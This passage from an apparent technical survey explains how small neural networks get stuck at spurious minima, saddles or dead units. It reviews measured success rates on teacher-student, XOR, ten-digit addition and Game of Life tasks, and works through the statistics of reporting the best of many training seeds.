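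A run that reaches the pentagon gets no gradient toward storing the sixth feature. The sixth column of W is zero and the sixth bias is negative, so the sixth output is zero for every input. When the sixth feature is active, the hidden vector is zero, and the negative biases keep the other five outputs at zero too. Small changes to the sixth column or bias therefore have no effect on the loss. For example, if the sixth bias is −0.5, the column can have any direction and any length up to 0.24 without changing the loss, compared with a length of 1.17 for the other five columns. The pentagon is a local minimum that is flat in these directions, and the sixth output is dead in the same sense as a dead student neuron.

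One run in Chen and colleagues' paper passes through three arrangements. It first settles at a square with three working corners and one dead one, while the other two outputs are constant at 1/12. The loss there is 0.153. Then a fourth working corner forms and the loss falls to 0.104. Finally a fifth forms, giving the pentagon, with a loss of 0.069. At each stage, five outputs can fire and one is dead.

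In nearly all the transitions in the paper, the dead outputs stay dead and the live ones become corners one by one. This holds whether a run starts with two, three, four or five live outputs. The only exception is the step from 5 to 5+, in which the sixth output becomes live again. In these runs, then, corners were missing mostly because outputs were dead, and the number of dead outputs near the start largely determined which polygon the run ended in.

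A run at 5+ is stuck for a different reason. All six outputs are live, but Chen and colleagues calculated the curvature there and found that every small change raises the loss, except rotating the whole figure, which leaves the loss unchanged. The loss at 5+ is still 28% higher than at the hexagon.

Chen and colleagues never saw gradient descent go from the pentagon to the hexagon, though they note that the step might occur with low probability. Their runs don't show how often ordinary training finds the hexagon, because neither of their two sets resembles the usual practice of starting from small random weights. They started one set near a square, with a small amount of noise, so that the runs would pass through arrangements with high loss. Of the 30 seeds in that set, they plotted only those in which the arrangement changed. They started another 400 runs from samples of a Bayesian posterior,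 a probability distribution over weights given the data, based on just 100 examples.

The sampling experiments drew from the posterior by running chains that started at random weights and moved through weight space, favouring low loss. With 4,000 examples, most chains began in the 5+ region and rarely left it. This isn't gradient descent, but it suggests that 5+ is easy to enter and hard to leave.

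### Telling a minimum from an unfinished run

The size of the gradient, the curvature and longer training help to tell whether a run is in a minimum or on a plateau, but each can be misleading on its own.

A run with a large gradient is unfinished, but a run with a small gradient may be unfinished too, because the gradient also vanishes at a saddle point. In the earlier example of x² − y², the gradient's length falls from 2 at the start to about 0.003 near step 345, in the middle of the plateau. A rule that stopped training when the length fell below 0.01 would stop on the plateau, although the loss can fall without limit.

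Where the gradient is zero, the curvature of the loss can show whether the point is a minimum or a saddle. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its eigenvalues give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions. If all the eigenvalues are positive, the point is a minimum. If any is negative, the loss decreases in the corresponding direction. For x² − y², the eigenvalues are 2 and −2, so the origin is a saddle.

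Zero eigenvalues are harder to interpret, and toy models have many of them. Sandbrink and colleagues labelled a stalled run a strict minimum if its smallest eigenvalue was above 0.00001, and grouped the rest as non-strict points or saddle regions. The rule is sensible for their networks, but a network with a dead neuron fails it even though the neuron is permanently stuck.

In the six-feature superposition model, the rule would exclude even the hexagon. The model has 18 parameters. At the hexagon and at 5+, the loss curves upwards in 17 directions and is flat in one, because rotating the figure doesn't change the outputs. At the pentagon, it curves upwards in 14 directions and is flat in four: the rotation, the two entries of the sixth column and the sixth bias. A researcher has to discount the flat directions that come from symmetry and examine the others separately. At the squares, Chen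 and colleagues found that the second derivatives depend on the direction of approach, so the ordinary curvature test doesn't apply.

If the loss eventually falls with longer training, the run was on a plateau. If it doesn't, the run may be in a minimum or may need more time. Sandbrink and colleagues ran gradient flow for up to two hours, then a second-order optimizer for up to two more. The second-order optimizer uses curvature as well as slope, so it converges much more precisely. In the setting they plotted, the final losses fell into two widely separated groups, so the threshold of 10⁻¹⁸ cleanly divided successes from failures. That evidence is strong, but it relies on knowing that the lowest loss is zero. In a superposition model the lowest loss is usually above zero, and a researcher who hasn't calculated it can't set such a threshold.

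A researcher can also add a little noise to the weights of a stalled run and resume training. A run at a saddle point will usually fall to a lower loss, whereas a run in a strict minimum will return to where it was. If a unit is dead, the noise has to be large enough to make it activate on some of the data. Otherwise the test will show only that small changes to the unit's weights don't affect the loss.

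### Why spare neurons open a way out

Student networks with more neurons than their teacher stall less often because an extra neuron can turn a spurious minimum into a point where the loss can still decrease. Adding a neuron with a readout of zero to a stuck student leaves its output and loss unchanged. But if the new neuron's activity is correlated with the student's remaining errors, changing its readout will reduce the loss.

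In the two-neuron trap above, no student neuron matches the teacher neuron at 0°. If a third student neuron pointed at 0° and had a readout of zero, the gradient on that readout would be about 0.39, which would push it towards the required negative value. The argument guarantees only that a useful direction exists, so a spare neuron that is dead or points the wrong way may not help.

Arjevani and Field (2022), in *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, worked out how many extra neurons are enough to remove particular families of spurious minima. Their teacher has d orthogonal neurons, each with a readout of 1, and the data are Gaussian and unlimited. Itay Safran and Ohad Shamir had already shown that spurious minima are common for such teachers. Arjevani and Field calculated the Hessian's eigenvalues at several families of these minima, before and after adding neurons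 to the student.

In the most symmetric family, adding one neuron turns the local minima into saddles. When the student has d neurons, the three eigenvalues in the relevant group are all positive. For large d, two approach 0.09 and 0.25, and the third grows with d. The extra neuron adds a fourth eigenvalue, (−1 − √5)/4π + 1/4, or about −0.0075, so the loss now decreases along d − 1 separate directions. The loss at these points hardly changes.

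A less symmetric family of spurious minima is harder to remove. With no spare neurons, these minima exist whenever d is at least 6. With one spare neuron, they still exist whenever d is at least 8, and only a second spare neuron removes them all. The two-neuron example, where teachers with readouts of one sign produced no traps, therefore doesn't generalize to larger teachers of that kind, which have traps even with unlimited data.

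A run that comes close to the saddle could stay on a plateau for a long time, because the curvature along the new escape direction, −0.0075, is tiny compared with the others. A wider student that seems stuck may therefore need more steps, whereas a student of the teacher's width may be stuck permanently.

Arjevani and Field proved their results for specific families of minima, so the results don't guarantee that a student with two spare neurons will succeed. Sandbrink and colleagues cite a broader count by Berfin Şimşek and colleagues, which compares the number of zero-gradient regions created by interchangeable neurons with the number of lowest-loss regions. The lowest-loss regions become more numerous once the student is about 1.5 times as wide as the teacher. Extra width helps, but Sandbrink and colleagues also cite experiments in which even students twice as wide as the teacher rarely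 matched some difficult teachers.

Width is also a less convenient remedy in superposition models. Widening a student network leaves its target and its lowest loss of zero unchanged, but adding a hidden dimension to a superposition model gives the features more room, which changes the best arrangement and its loss. Training a model with three hidden dimensions therefore can't show whether training finds the hexagon in two.

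## How often small networks reach the known optimum

Measuring a success rate requires a definite standard of success. For a student network trained to copy a teacher network, the standard is zero loss. For a task with exact rules, such as adding two numbers, the standard is correct answers, and researchers can prove that a network can meet it by setting the weights by hand. Researchers have measured both kinds of rate for networks known to be large enough to succeed, and the rates range from 0 to 100%, sometimes for the same task.

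### Students with orthogonal teachers

The largest set of measurements comes from *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2017). The paper uses the same kind of teacher as Arjevani and Field, with k orthogonal neurons, and a student with n neurons. There are no biases, and the student's readouts are fixed at 1, so training changes only its weight vectors. The expected loss for Gaussian inputs has an exact formula, so gradient descent needed no data set. The lack of biases makes training easier, because any neuron with nonzero weights is active on half of the inputs and can't die in the way described earlier.

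Safran and Shamir tried every combination of k and n up to 20 in which the student was at least as wide as the teacher, and did 1,000 runs in each of these 210 settings. They drew the starting weights by the Xavier method, used a fixed step size of 0.1 and stopped a run when the gradient for each neuron had a norm of at most 10⁻⁹.

A tiny gradient doesn't prove that a run has reached a minimum, so they checked the endpoints of the failed runs. Suppose that the gradient at an endpoint has length at most ε, that the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least λ in every direction, and that B limits how quickly the curvature can change nearby. Moving a distance t in any direction then changes the loss by at least

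−εt + λt²/2 − Bt³/6

Very close to the endpoint, the first term is the largest, and the loss might fall slightly. A little further out, the second term is larger, and the loss must be higher than at the endpoint. If the loss is higher everywhere on a small sphere around the endpoint, there has to be a local minimum inside the sphere. In every verified case, this minimum was less than 0.000002 from the endpoint. A separate bound showed that its loss was above zero. These calculations had guaranteed precision, so rounding errors can't have created the minima.

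The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a verified spurious minimum:

| Teacher neurons | Student of the same width | Student with one spare neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | None found |
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 58.5% | 0.3% |
| 14 | 73.6% | 5.5% |
| 16 | 85.1% | 18.0% |
| 18 | 90.0% | 36.9% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% |
| 20 | 94.0% | Not run |

With fewer than six neurons, every run seemed to reach the global minimum. With 20, only about one run in twenty did, and another 0.9% stopped at points that Safran and Shamir couldn't verify. No runs failed when the student network had two or more spare neurons, in tests of up to 20 student neurons.

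The failed runs came close to zero loss. With 20 neurons, their average loss was 0.033. A student that always outputs the teacher's average value has a loss of about 3.4, so a typical failed run had removed 99% of the error. Anyone who didn't know that the lowest loss was zero could easily have mistaken such a run for a success.

The failure rate can be above zero even if none of 1,000 runs fail. Safran and Shamir found no spurious minimum for nine teacher neurons and ten student neurons, but Arjevani and Field later proved that one exists. If 0.3% of runs ended at that minimum, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of 1,000 runs did.

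These rates are from 2017, but they still hold because the loss can be computed exactly and the program is public. Sandbrink and colleagues later trained the readouts and biases as well, using 10,000 data points, and 19% of their students failed to copy even the easiest four-neuron teachers with four inputs. Safran and Shamir saw no failures at that size.

### When all the seeds agree

Large superposition models appear to behave quite differently. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, ten seeds gave almost the same loss in models with 10,000 features. The researchers had expected more variation near the width at which a network begins to represent every feature, because physical systems fluctuate more near a phase transition. But the fraction of features represented varied only slightly more between seeds there, and the spread of the loss did not peak.

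The runs had also stopped improving. In one example with 200 hidden dimensions and an average of 64 active features, the loss levelled off before step 20,000 and stayed flat for the last 5,000 of the 30,000 steps. Training for up to 50,000 steps didn't change the results.

A single run is therefore a good guide to the loss this recipe produces, but all ten runs could have stopped above the lowest possible loss.

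Student networks trained from different seeds can agree closely without reaching the optimum. Three of the 1,000 six-neuron runs failed, and all three ended at the same point, to within about 0.00000001, once Safran and Shamir allowed for the order of the neurons. With 20 neurons, a researcher who trained ten students would have a 59% chance of seeing no successes. In that case, most of the ten losses would be a few hundredths, and comparing the seeds would not reveal that a loss of zero was attainable.

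Showing that a run is close to the optimum takes a limit that no choice of weights can beat. *Emergent phases of superposition* has such a limit for one part of the problem. The interference between two features depends on the cosine of the angle between their directions. For n directions in m dimensions, the average squared cosine can't be lower than

(n − m) / (m(n − 1))

The Welch bound for 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions is about 0.0009, which corresponds to a typical cosine of 0.03. The researchers trained a variant of the model in which all feature vectors had to have the same length, and its cosines reached the bound in every setting they tested. In wide networks, the variant's loss was very close to that of the ordinary model.

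Reaching the lowest possible average squared cosine is better evidence of a good solution than agreement between seeds, but it doesn't prove that the solution is optimal. The loss also depends on the shape of the interference distribution, and the researchers have no bound on how much a network could gain by changing that shape. Their runs may well be near the global minimum, but the ten seeds don't show that they are.

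### Four data points and two optimizers

Training can often fail to reach the known optimum even when the data set has only four points. In *Local Minima in Training of Neural Networks* (2016), Świrszcz, Czarnecki and Pascanu trained networks with two inputs, h hidden units and one output on the XOR problem, where the correct output is 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. Two hidden ReLU units are enough, since ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) gives the right answer for all four points.

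They also made a harder version, the flattened XOR. Its four points, (0, 1), (0.2, 0.6), (0.6, 0.2) and (1, 0), lie almost on a straight line, and the correct answer alternates from one to the next. The table shows the percentage of runs that solved each problem, first with ordinary gradient descent and then with Adam. The sigmoid is a smooth activation function that rises from 0 to 1.

| Hidden units | XOR, ReLU | XOR, sigmoid | Flattened, ReLU | Flattened, sigmoid |
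|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23 / 28 | 90 / 79 | 16 / 7 | 62 / 0 |
| 3 | 47 / 52 | 100 / 98 | 33 / 34 | 100 / 0 |
| 4 | 70 / 68 | 100 / 100 | 66 / 50 | 100 / 2 |
| 5 | 80 / 81 | 100 / 100 | 68 / 51 | 100 / 27 |
| 6 | 89 / 91 | 100 / 100 | 69 / 61 | 100 / 17 |
| 7 | 89 / 97 | 100 / 100 | 86 / 69 | 100 / 58 |

The most surprising entry is for three sigmoid units on the flattened problem. Gradient descent solved it every time and Adam never did, even though the network, the four points and the best possible result were the same.

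Świrszcz and colleagues concluded that Adam tends to make networks more likely to get stuck. This is clearly true of sigmoid networks on the flattened points, but not of ReLU networks on ordinary XOR, where Adam did slightly better at five of the six widths. They also note that stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a random part of the data, can solve the flattened problem with two hidden units.

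Strictly speaking, these traps are not minima in the sigmoid networks, because they don't lie at any finite setting of the weights. In a failed run, the weights keep growing as the sigmoids approach step functions. The run still counts as stalled because it ends with wrong answers to a problem that the network could solve.

### Adding ten-digit numbers

Dimitris Papailiopoulos keeps a public list, the AdderBoard, of the smallest transformers that can add two ten-digit numbers. A network qualifies if it gets at least 99% of 10,000 random sums right. It must produce the answer one digit at a time, using a general-purpose program that contains no addition rules. A parameter used in several places counts once, and fixed position encodings don't count.

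The list has separate rankings for hand-set and trained weights. In April 2026, the smallest hand-set transformer had 10 parameters and the smallest trained one had 62. Both scored 100%. The competition began with two networks trained by AI coding agents, one by Codex with 1,644 parameters and one by Claude Code with 6,080.

The 10-parameter and 62-parameter networks have different architectures, and the designer of the smaller one could build it around a known solution, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of having to learn the solution. Measuring that effect would require training the 10-parameter architecture many times and counting the successes. The AdderBoard has no such counts, because an entry needs only one working set of weights.

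The apparent minimum size for trained networks has also fallen as people changed their methods. Several entrants saw accuracy drop sharply in networks with fewer than about 800 parameters, but 17 of the 19 trained networks on the list are smaller than that.

*MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, March 2026), which gives some information about seeds, describes a trained transformer with 57 parameters that was not on the April list. It got all 10,010 test sums right, including ten chosen to be difficult. Zarechnev compares it with hand-set networks of 36 to 40 parameters and estimates that learning the weights takes 1.43 times as many parameters as setting them by hand. Compared with the ten-parameter entry, the factor would be 5.7.

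The difficult part of addition is carrying. In 9999999999 + 1, the carry has to travel through every digit, and a network that has learned only to add pairs of digits will fail. Networks almost never see this in random training sums, because fewer than one in a billion has a carry that starts in the last column and passes through nine columns that each add up to 9.

Zarechnev therefore filled the early part of training with sums that involve many carries. In an earlier version, these made up 30% of the examples, and the program removed them once the network got more than 90% of digits right. Accuracy then dropped, and the program put them back. When the share was larger, this cycle never settled. The new version started at 80% and reduced the share on a fixed schedule, regardless of the network's accuracy. According to Zarechnev, this raised the proportion of successful seeds from about 10%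 to 100%.

That claim rests on small numbers. About one seed in ten succeeded with the old curriculum in a 75-parameter network, while all three seeds succeeded with the new curriculum in a 74-parameter network. If the true success rate were still 10%, the chance of three successes in three runs would be one in a thousand, so the improvement is probably real. The 100% success rate is much less certain, because a true rate of 37% would produce the same result about one time in twenty.

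The figure also does not cover the record network. The results table in the project's code repository, *MicroAdder* by evindor (Zarechnev's username), lists three successful seeds for the 74-parameter network but only one each for the 67- and 57-parameter networks. Zarechnev describes the write-up as a weekend project and "not a real scientific paper", so the rates seem to deserve little weight as evidence.

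The measured success rate also depends on how long each run trains. In a typical run, the network learns to get 50 to 70% of individual digits right in the first 20,000 steps, but still gets almost no complete sums right. Its accuracy on complete sums then rises from near zero to over 90% within a few thousand steps. The 57-parameter network made this jump at step 44,000 of 60,000. Stopping every run at step 20,000 would have given a success rate of zero.

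### The Game of Life

Three groups have measured success rates on John Conway's Game of Life using nearly identical networks, and got very different results. The game uses a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes or stays alive, a cell with exactly two keeps its current state, and all other cells die or stay dead. The network's task is to predict the next grid from the current one.

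Springer and Kenyon (2020), in *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, worked out weights that do this perfectly. Let N be the number of live neighbours, and let c be 1 if the cell itself is alive and 0 if it is dead. Their network computes two numbers for each cell and combines them:

a = ReLU(N + 0.1c − 3)

b = ReLU(N + c − 2)

output = ReLU(b − 10a)

The output is 1 for a dead cell with three live neighbours (a = 0, b = 1), a live cell with three (a = 0.1, b = 2) and a live cell with two. With four or more neighbours, a is at least 1, so 10a is larger than b and the output is 0. With too few neighbours, b is 0 and so is the output. A last layer converts the result into a probability close to 0 or 1. The network has 25 weights, and Springer and Kenyon consider it the smallest ordinary ReLU network that can compute the rule.

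They then trained networks of exactly this shape, each on a million random 32 by 32 grids with varying proportions of live cells. They used Adam with a learning rate of 0.001 and counted a run as successful only if its predictions were perfect. Three of 64 runs succeeded (about 4.7%). For networks that had to predict two to five steps ahead, with the minimal network repeated once for each step, none of the 64 runs succeeded.

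Wider networks did better. For one step, more than half of the runs succeeded once the network had three times as many filters in each hidden layer. Two steps required four times as many, and for three or more steps, even 24 times as many weren't enough to reach 50%. Difficulty didn't rise steadily with the number of steps, since wide networks did better at four steps than at three. Springer and Kenyon suggested noise, quirks of the data or some similarity between the longer problems as possible explanations.

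They also tested how much a successful run depended on its starting weights. They took the initial weights of one successful minimal network, reversed the sign of one at random and trained the network again, repeating this 128 times. About 80% of these runs succeeded, compared with 4.7% from fresh starts, so good starting points lie near other good ones. When they instead reversed one sign in the finished network and retrained it, about 90% of the copies failed, so starting one sign away from a perfect solution was hardly better than starting fresh.

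Success also depended on the training grids. When 35% of cells were alive in every grid, 14% of minimal networks succeeded, about twice the rate at 40% and three times the rate at 30%. Springer and Kenyon tried dozens of densities, so chance probably raised the highest figure somewhat. But networks with twice as many filters also did much better at 35 and 40%, so the peak was unlikely to be only noise.

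Bibin and Dereventsov (2024), in *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning*, got much higher success rates. They removed the last layer, leaving 23 weights, and minimized squared error on larger random grids with 38% of cells alive. They trained 100 networks with each of ten optimizers. With Adam, 24% of the ReLU networks learned to predict one step, and 89% did when the first ReLU was replaced with tanh.

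No optimizer was best for both networks, and a ranking from one would have been badly wrong for the other. Of the ten optimizers, Adafactor had the highest success rate with tanh, at 92%, but tied for the lowest with ReLU, at 3%.

Bibin and Dereventsov trained networks on a single symmetrical grid, which they designed to contain the patterns that matter most. For one-step prediction, the grid helped only some networks, and it lowered the success rate of tanh networks trained with Adafactor from 92% to 69%. For two steps, it raised the rate for tanh networks trained with AdamW from 18% to 77%, but ReLU networks of the same kind never exceeded 5%. No minimal network learned to predict three or more steps in any of their experiments.

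Even on random grids, 1% to 2% of these two-step ReLU networks succeeded with some optimizers. This is consistent with Springer and Kenyon's finding of zero successes in 64 runs. If the true rate is 2%, there is a 27% chance that all 64 runs fail.

The success rates reported by Bibin and Dereventsov are slightly inflated, because they chose the learning rate with the most successes and then evaluated it on the same random data. This can't fully explain their ReLU result, since the learning rate they chose for Adam, 0.001, was the same as in the earlier study.

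Ahmed and Davis (2026), in *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics*, changed the activation function and otherwise stayed close to the original network. They used Adam at the same learning rate, with half of the cells alive by default, and ran each activation function 16 times. Networks with ReLU, tanh or sigmoid never succeeded. Those with a squaring activation or SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU that dips slightly below zero, each succeeded in 15 runs.

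The best results came from a polynomial activation, w₀ + w₁x + w₂x², whose three coefficients the network learns for each filter. All 128 runs succeeded, and they still did when Ahmed and Davis froze the ordinary weights after the first layer, leaving 29 trainable parameters. When they froze the polynomial coefficients instead, 78% succeeded.

This activation suits the task because a cell's next state depends only on N + c/2, and the cell will be alive exactly when this number is 2.5, 3 or 3.5. A parabola with its peak at 3 separates those values from all the others, so one filter and one curve are enough. A ReLU network needs two filters that fit together precisely to produce the same bump.

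A good fit of this kind isn't necessary, however. PReLU, a ReLU with an adjustable slope for negative inputs, has no curve, yet it succeeded in 124 of 128 runs, and in all 128 when the later weights were frozen. With the slope fixed at 0.25, the success rate fell to 59%.

Even the polynomial network's perfect record depended on the training grids. It succeeded in 13 of 16 runs when 30% of cells were alive, and in none when 95% were, since almost every cell then dies at the next step. At 35%, the density that had worked best for Springer and Kenyon, it succeeded in 15 of 16. With twice as many filters at that density, it succeeded in 11 of 16. With so few runs, the drop could be chance, but it doesn't suggest that extra width always helps.

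These are the one-step results for minimal networks trained with Adam on random grids:

| Study | Activation | Live cells | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Springer and Kenyon | ReLU | 0 to 100% | 3 of 64 |
| Springer and Kenyon | ReLU | 35% | 14% of 128 |
| Bibin and Dereventsov | ReLU | 38% | 24 of 100 |
| Bibin and Dereventsov | Tanh, then ReLU | 38% | 89 of 100 |
| Ahmed and Davis | ReLU | 50% | 0 of 16 |
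| Ahmed and Davis | Tanh | 50% | 0 of 16 |
| Ahmed and Davis | PReLU | 50% | 124 of 128 |
| Ahmed and Davis | Polynomial | 50% | 128 of 128 |

Some of the disagreement over ReLU is sampling error. If the true success rate were 4.7%, a set of 16 runs would contain no successes almost half the time. If it were 24%, that would happen in only about one set in 80, so the recipes used by Bibin and Dereventsov and by Ahmed and Davis almost certainly have different success rates.

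For tanh, chance can't explain the difference between 89 out of 100 and 0 out of 16. Bibin and Dereventsov used tanh only in the first layer, had no final sigmoid, minimized a different loss and chose a learning rate 30 times as high. Nobody has changed these one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most. Suitable weights exist for both versions, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain the difference.

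The rules of the Game of Life are the same in every row of the table, and every network in it is large enough to implement them. Each success rate therefore belongs to a recipe rather than to the task. A figure such as 4.7% describes ReLU networks trained with a particular mix of grids, optimizer and number of steps.

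## The arithmetic of keeping the best run, and what a full report contains

A recipe that nearly always fails will still produce a network that matches the derived optimum if it is run with enough seeds. The success rate determines how many seeds this takes. Reversing this calculation shows what a reader can infer about the success rate from the best run alone. In this section, p is the success rate, not the probability that a feature is active.

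### From a success rate to a best run

A single run fails with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N

A successful run has the lowest possible loss, so keeping the run with the lowest loss means keeping a successful one whenever there is one. The formula therefore also gives the probability that the published run is at the global minimum.

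Suppose p is 6%, slightly above the rate that Springer and Kenyon measured for minimal networks on the Game of Life. Ten runs then have a 46% chance of including a success, and 49 runs have a 95% chance. The table gives the chance for other rates:

| Success rate | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | Over 99.99% |
| 6% | 46.1% | 99.8% | Over 99.99% |
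| 50% | 99.9% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |

A reader who sees only the best of 1000 runs can't tell a 1% success rate from a 50% one, because at either rate at least one run will almost certainly succeed.

If each run succeeds independently with probability p, a researcher needs ln(1 − c)/ln(1 − p) runs, rounded up, for a probability of at least c that one or more succeed. For small p, this is about 3/p runs for 95% and 4.6/p runs for 99%.

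### From a best run back to the success rate

Suppose a paper reports only that the best of 1000 runs matched the derived optimum. A very low success rate would make this result unlikely. The 95% lower bound is the rate at which the result would have just a 5% chance of occurring:

1 − (1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.95^(1/1000) ≈ 0.005%

That is about one run in 19,500. The upper bound is 100%, because the best run would also match if every run did.

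If none of the 1000 runs matched, the reader gets an upper bound instead. Setting (1 − p)^1000 = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.3%. These are the bounds for other numbers of runs:

| Runs | Lower bound on p if the best run matched | Upper bound on p if none matched |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 26% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 3% |
| 1000 | 0.005% | 0.3% |

With more runs, a failure is more informative about p and a success is less informative. A match from a single run chosen before training gives a lower bound on p a thousand times higher than a match from the best of 1000 runs.

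Counting the matches would remove most of this uncertainty. If 600 of the 1000 runs matched, the 95% interval for p would be about 57% to 63%. If only one matched, the interval would be about 0.003% to 0.6%. In both cases the researcher could truthfully write that the best of 1000 runs matched.

The upper bound also applies to solutions that nobody has seen. If a better solution attracts 0.1% of runs, a set of 1000 runs will miss it 37% of the time. When researchers use the best of 1000 runs as a stand-in for an unknown optimum, they can exclude a better solution with 95% confidence only if it would attract at least 0.3% of runs.

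All these bounds assume that the researcher fixed the number of runs in advance. Someone who keeps training until a run matches will eventually get a match at any success rate above zero.

### Dropping the worst of ten

Elhage and colleagues dropped the worst of ten runs for their phase diagrams, which removes every stalled run only if at most one of the ten stalled.

If each run stalls with probability 10%, the probability of no stalled runs in ten is 0.9^10, or 34.9%, and the probability of exactly one is 10 × 0.1 × 0.9^9, or 38.7%. In the remaining 26.4% of cases, two or more runs stall, and at least one of them remains after the cut. On a grid of 100 points, about 26 would then mix two or more structures.

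Most of these mixtures would contain few stalled runs. On average, stalled runs would make up 3.9% of the runs kept, compared with 10% before the cut. But the problem grows quickly with the stall rate. If 30% of runs stall, at least one stalled run would be kept at 85% of the points.

An average over two structures may describe neither of them. Suppose that eight of the nine remaining runs in the six-feature model end at the hexagon, with a loss of 0.0482, and one ends at the pentagon, with a loss of 0.0687. Their average loss is 0.0505, which is 5% above the hexagon's loss and is not the loss of any arrangement in the model. A reader might mistake the average for the loss of a hexagon that needed more training.

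### The lowest of N losses

The success formula treats every failure alike. To describe the losses themselves, let F(x) be the probability that one run ends with a loss of x or lower. The lowest of N losses is above x only if all N are, so

P(lowest loss ≤ x) = 1 − (1 − F(x))^N

The earlier formula is the special case in which x is the lowest attainable loss.

Half of the time, the best of ten runs has a loss in the lowest 6.7% of those the recipe produces, and the best of 1000 has one in the lowest 0.07%. If no two losses are exactly equal, one more run after the first N has a 1/(N + 1) chance of beating the current best, because each of the N + 1 runs is equally likely to have the lowest loss.

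Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, based a method of reporting results in language research on this mathematics. They plot the expected result of the best run against the number of runs tried. Their scores are accuracies, so they keep the highest instead of the lowest, and they vary settings such as the learning rate as well as the seed. They trained two kinds of model 50 times each to classify the sentiment of sentences. Logistic regression, a simple linear method, had the higher expected accuracy for budgets of up to ten runs, and a convolutional network did better with larger budgets. Comparing only the best score from each model would not have shown that the ranking depends on the budget.

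A researcher can estimate the whole curve from one batch of runs. Suppose 3 of 50 runs succeeded, and the researcher wants to know how often the best of ten would be a success. Drawing ten results from the 50 with replacement gives 1 − (47/50)^10, or 46%. Drawing without replacement gives 50%. Dodge and colleagues used the first method. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that it underestimates the best result on average, whereas the second method is unbiased.

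In their reply, *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) found that the unbiased method varies more from sample to sample. In their simulations, the original method had the smaller mean squared error. When they drew samples of 15 to 30 from 100 trials of each of two real models, the unbiased method picked the wrong model more often.

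The uncertainty from having so few runs matters more than the choice between these two methods. Tang and colleagues tested the bootstrap, a common method that estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed results. When they used 50 results to estimate the best of 20, the bootstrap's nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time. Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, fixed this by bounding the distribution for a single run and then converting those bounds into bounds for the best of k. They also showed why bounds are necessary, using two samples of 25 trials from the same experiments that led to opposite conclusions about whether one text classifier ever beat another.

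The same conversion works for a success rate. For 3 successes in 50 runs, the 95% interval for p is 1.3% to 16.6%. Applying the success formula to both ends gives a 12% to 84% chance that the best of ten runs is a success. Fifty runs are enough to show that the recipe usually fails, but not enough to show whether a ten-run search is likely to succeed.

### When the losses are noisy

Researchers often measure a loss on a random sample of data, so the measured loss is partly luck. Keeping the lowest of several such measurements favours lucky runs.

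Suppose each feature in the two-feature model is active 5% of the time. The antipodal pair then has a true loss of 0.000833, all of it from the 1 in 400 examples in which both features are active. Even when measured on a million random examples, the loss has a standard deviation of about 0.000026, or 3% of the true value.

Suppose ten runs all end at exactly this configuration, and the researcher measures the loss of each on a separate sample of a million examples. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst, 2018) gives the expected advantage of the best of several draws from a bell curve over the average as 1.16 standard deviations for five draws and 1.54 for ten. The lowest of the ten measured losses would therefore be about 5% below the true loss, even though the networks are identical. For the best of 1000, the advantage is 3.24 standard deviations,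 or about 10% of the loss. The researcher might then wrongly conclude that training had found a better configuration than the calculated one.

The remedy is to choose the run on one sample and measure its loss again on another, because luck in the first measurement doesn't carry over to the second. Bajgar and colleagues give a formula in which the expected advantage on the second sample, in standard deviations, equals the advantage on the first multiplied by the correlation between the two scores. For ten identical networks the correlation is zero, so the apparent advantage disappears.

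The correlation can also be low for real networks. Bajgar and colleagues trained an image classifier 74 times and a reading-comprehension model 370 times, changing only the seed. The correlations between scores on the two samples were 0.10 and 0.18, so picking the best seed on one sample hardly helped on the other. When they also varied the recipe for the reading model, the correlation rose to 0.83, and the expected accuracy rose from 61.3% for one run to 63.3% for the best of five and 63.5% for the best of 20.

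A second sample gives an unbiased estimate of the chosen run's loss, but another run may have a lower true loss. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) states that no unbiased estimator exists for the best true value in a group from noisy measurements alone. Measurement noise is easier to reduce or avoid in toy models, because their data are easy to generate and the loss sometimes has an exact formula, as it did for Safran and Shamir.

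### Choosing by loss or by resemblance

These formulas assume that the researcher keeps the run with the lowest loss. If the researcher instead keeps the run that looks most like the prediction, a wrong prediction can look right.

If someone wrongly predicts that a pentagon is the best arrangement in the six-feature model, and 1% of runs end there, a search through 1000 runs for the best pentagon will almost certainly find one. Selecting the run with the lowest loss doesn't depend on what the researcher hoped to see, and it would show the prediction was wrong as soon as one run reached the hexagon, or even the 5+ arrangement, since both have lower losses than the pentagon.

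Researchers can select runs by resemblance without intending to. They may discard a run as failed because its picture is messy, adjust the learning rate until the expected shape appears, or decide after seeing the weights how close counts as a match. *Let's Play Again* (2019), a study of networks that play Atari games, warns that researchers who select seeds can easily and unknowingly run into the multiple-comparisons problem, in which a search through enough results will find almost any pattern by chance.

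Researchers therefore have to fix the match criterion before training. For the hexagon, it could require a loss within 1% of 0.0482 and angles of 57 to 63 degrees between neighbouring feature directions. They also have to specify in advance which differences don't count, such as rotating the hexagon or relabelling its corners.

### What the seed literature recommends

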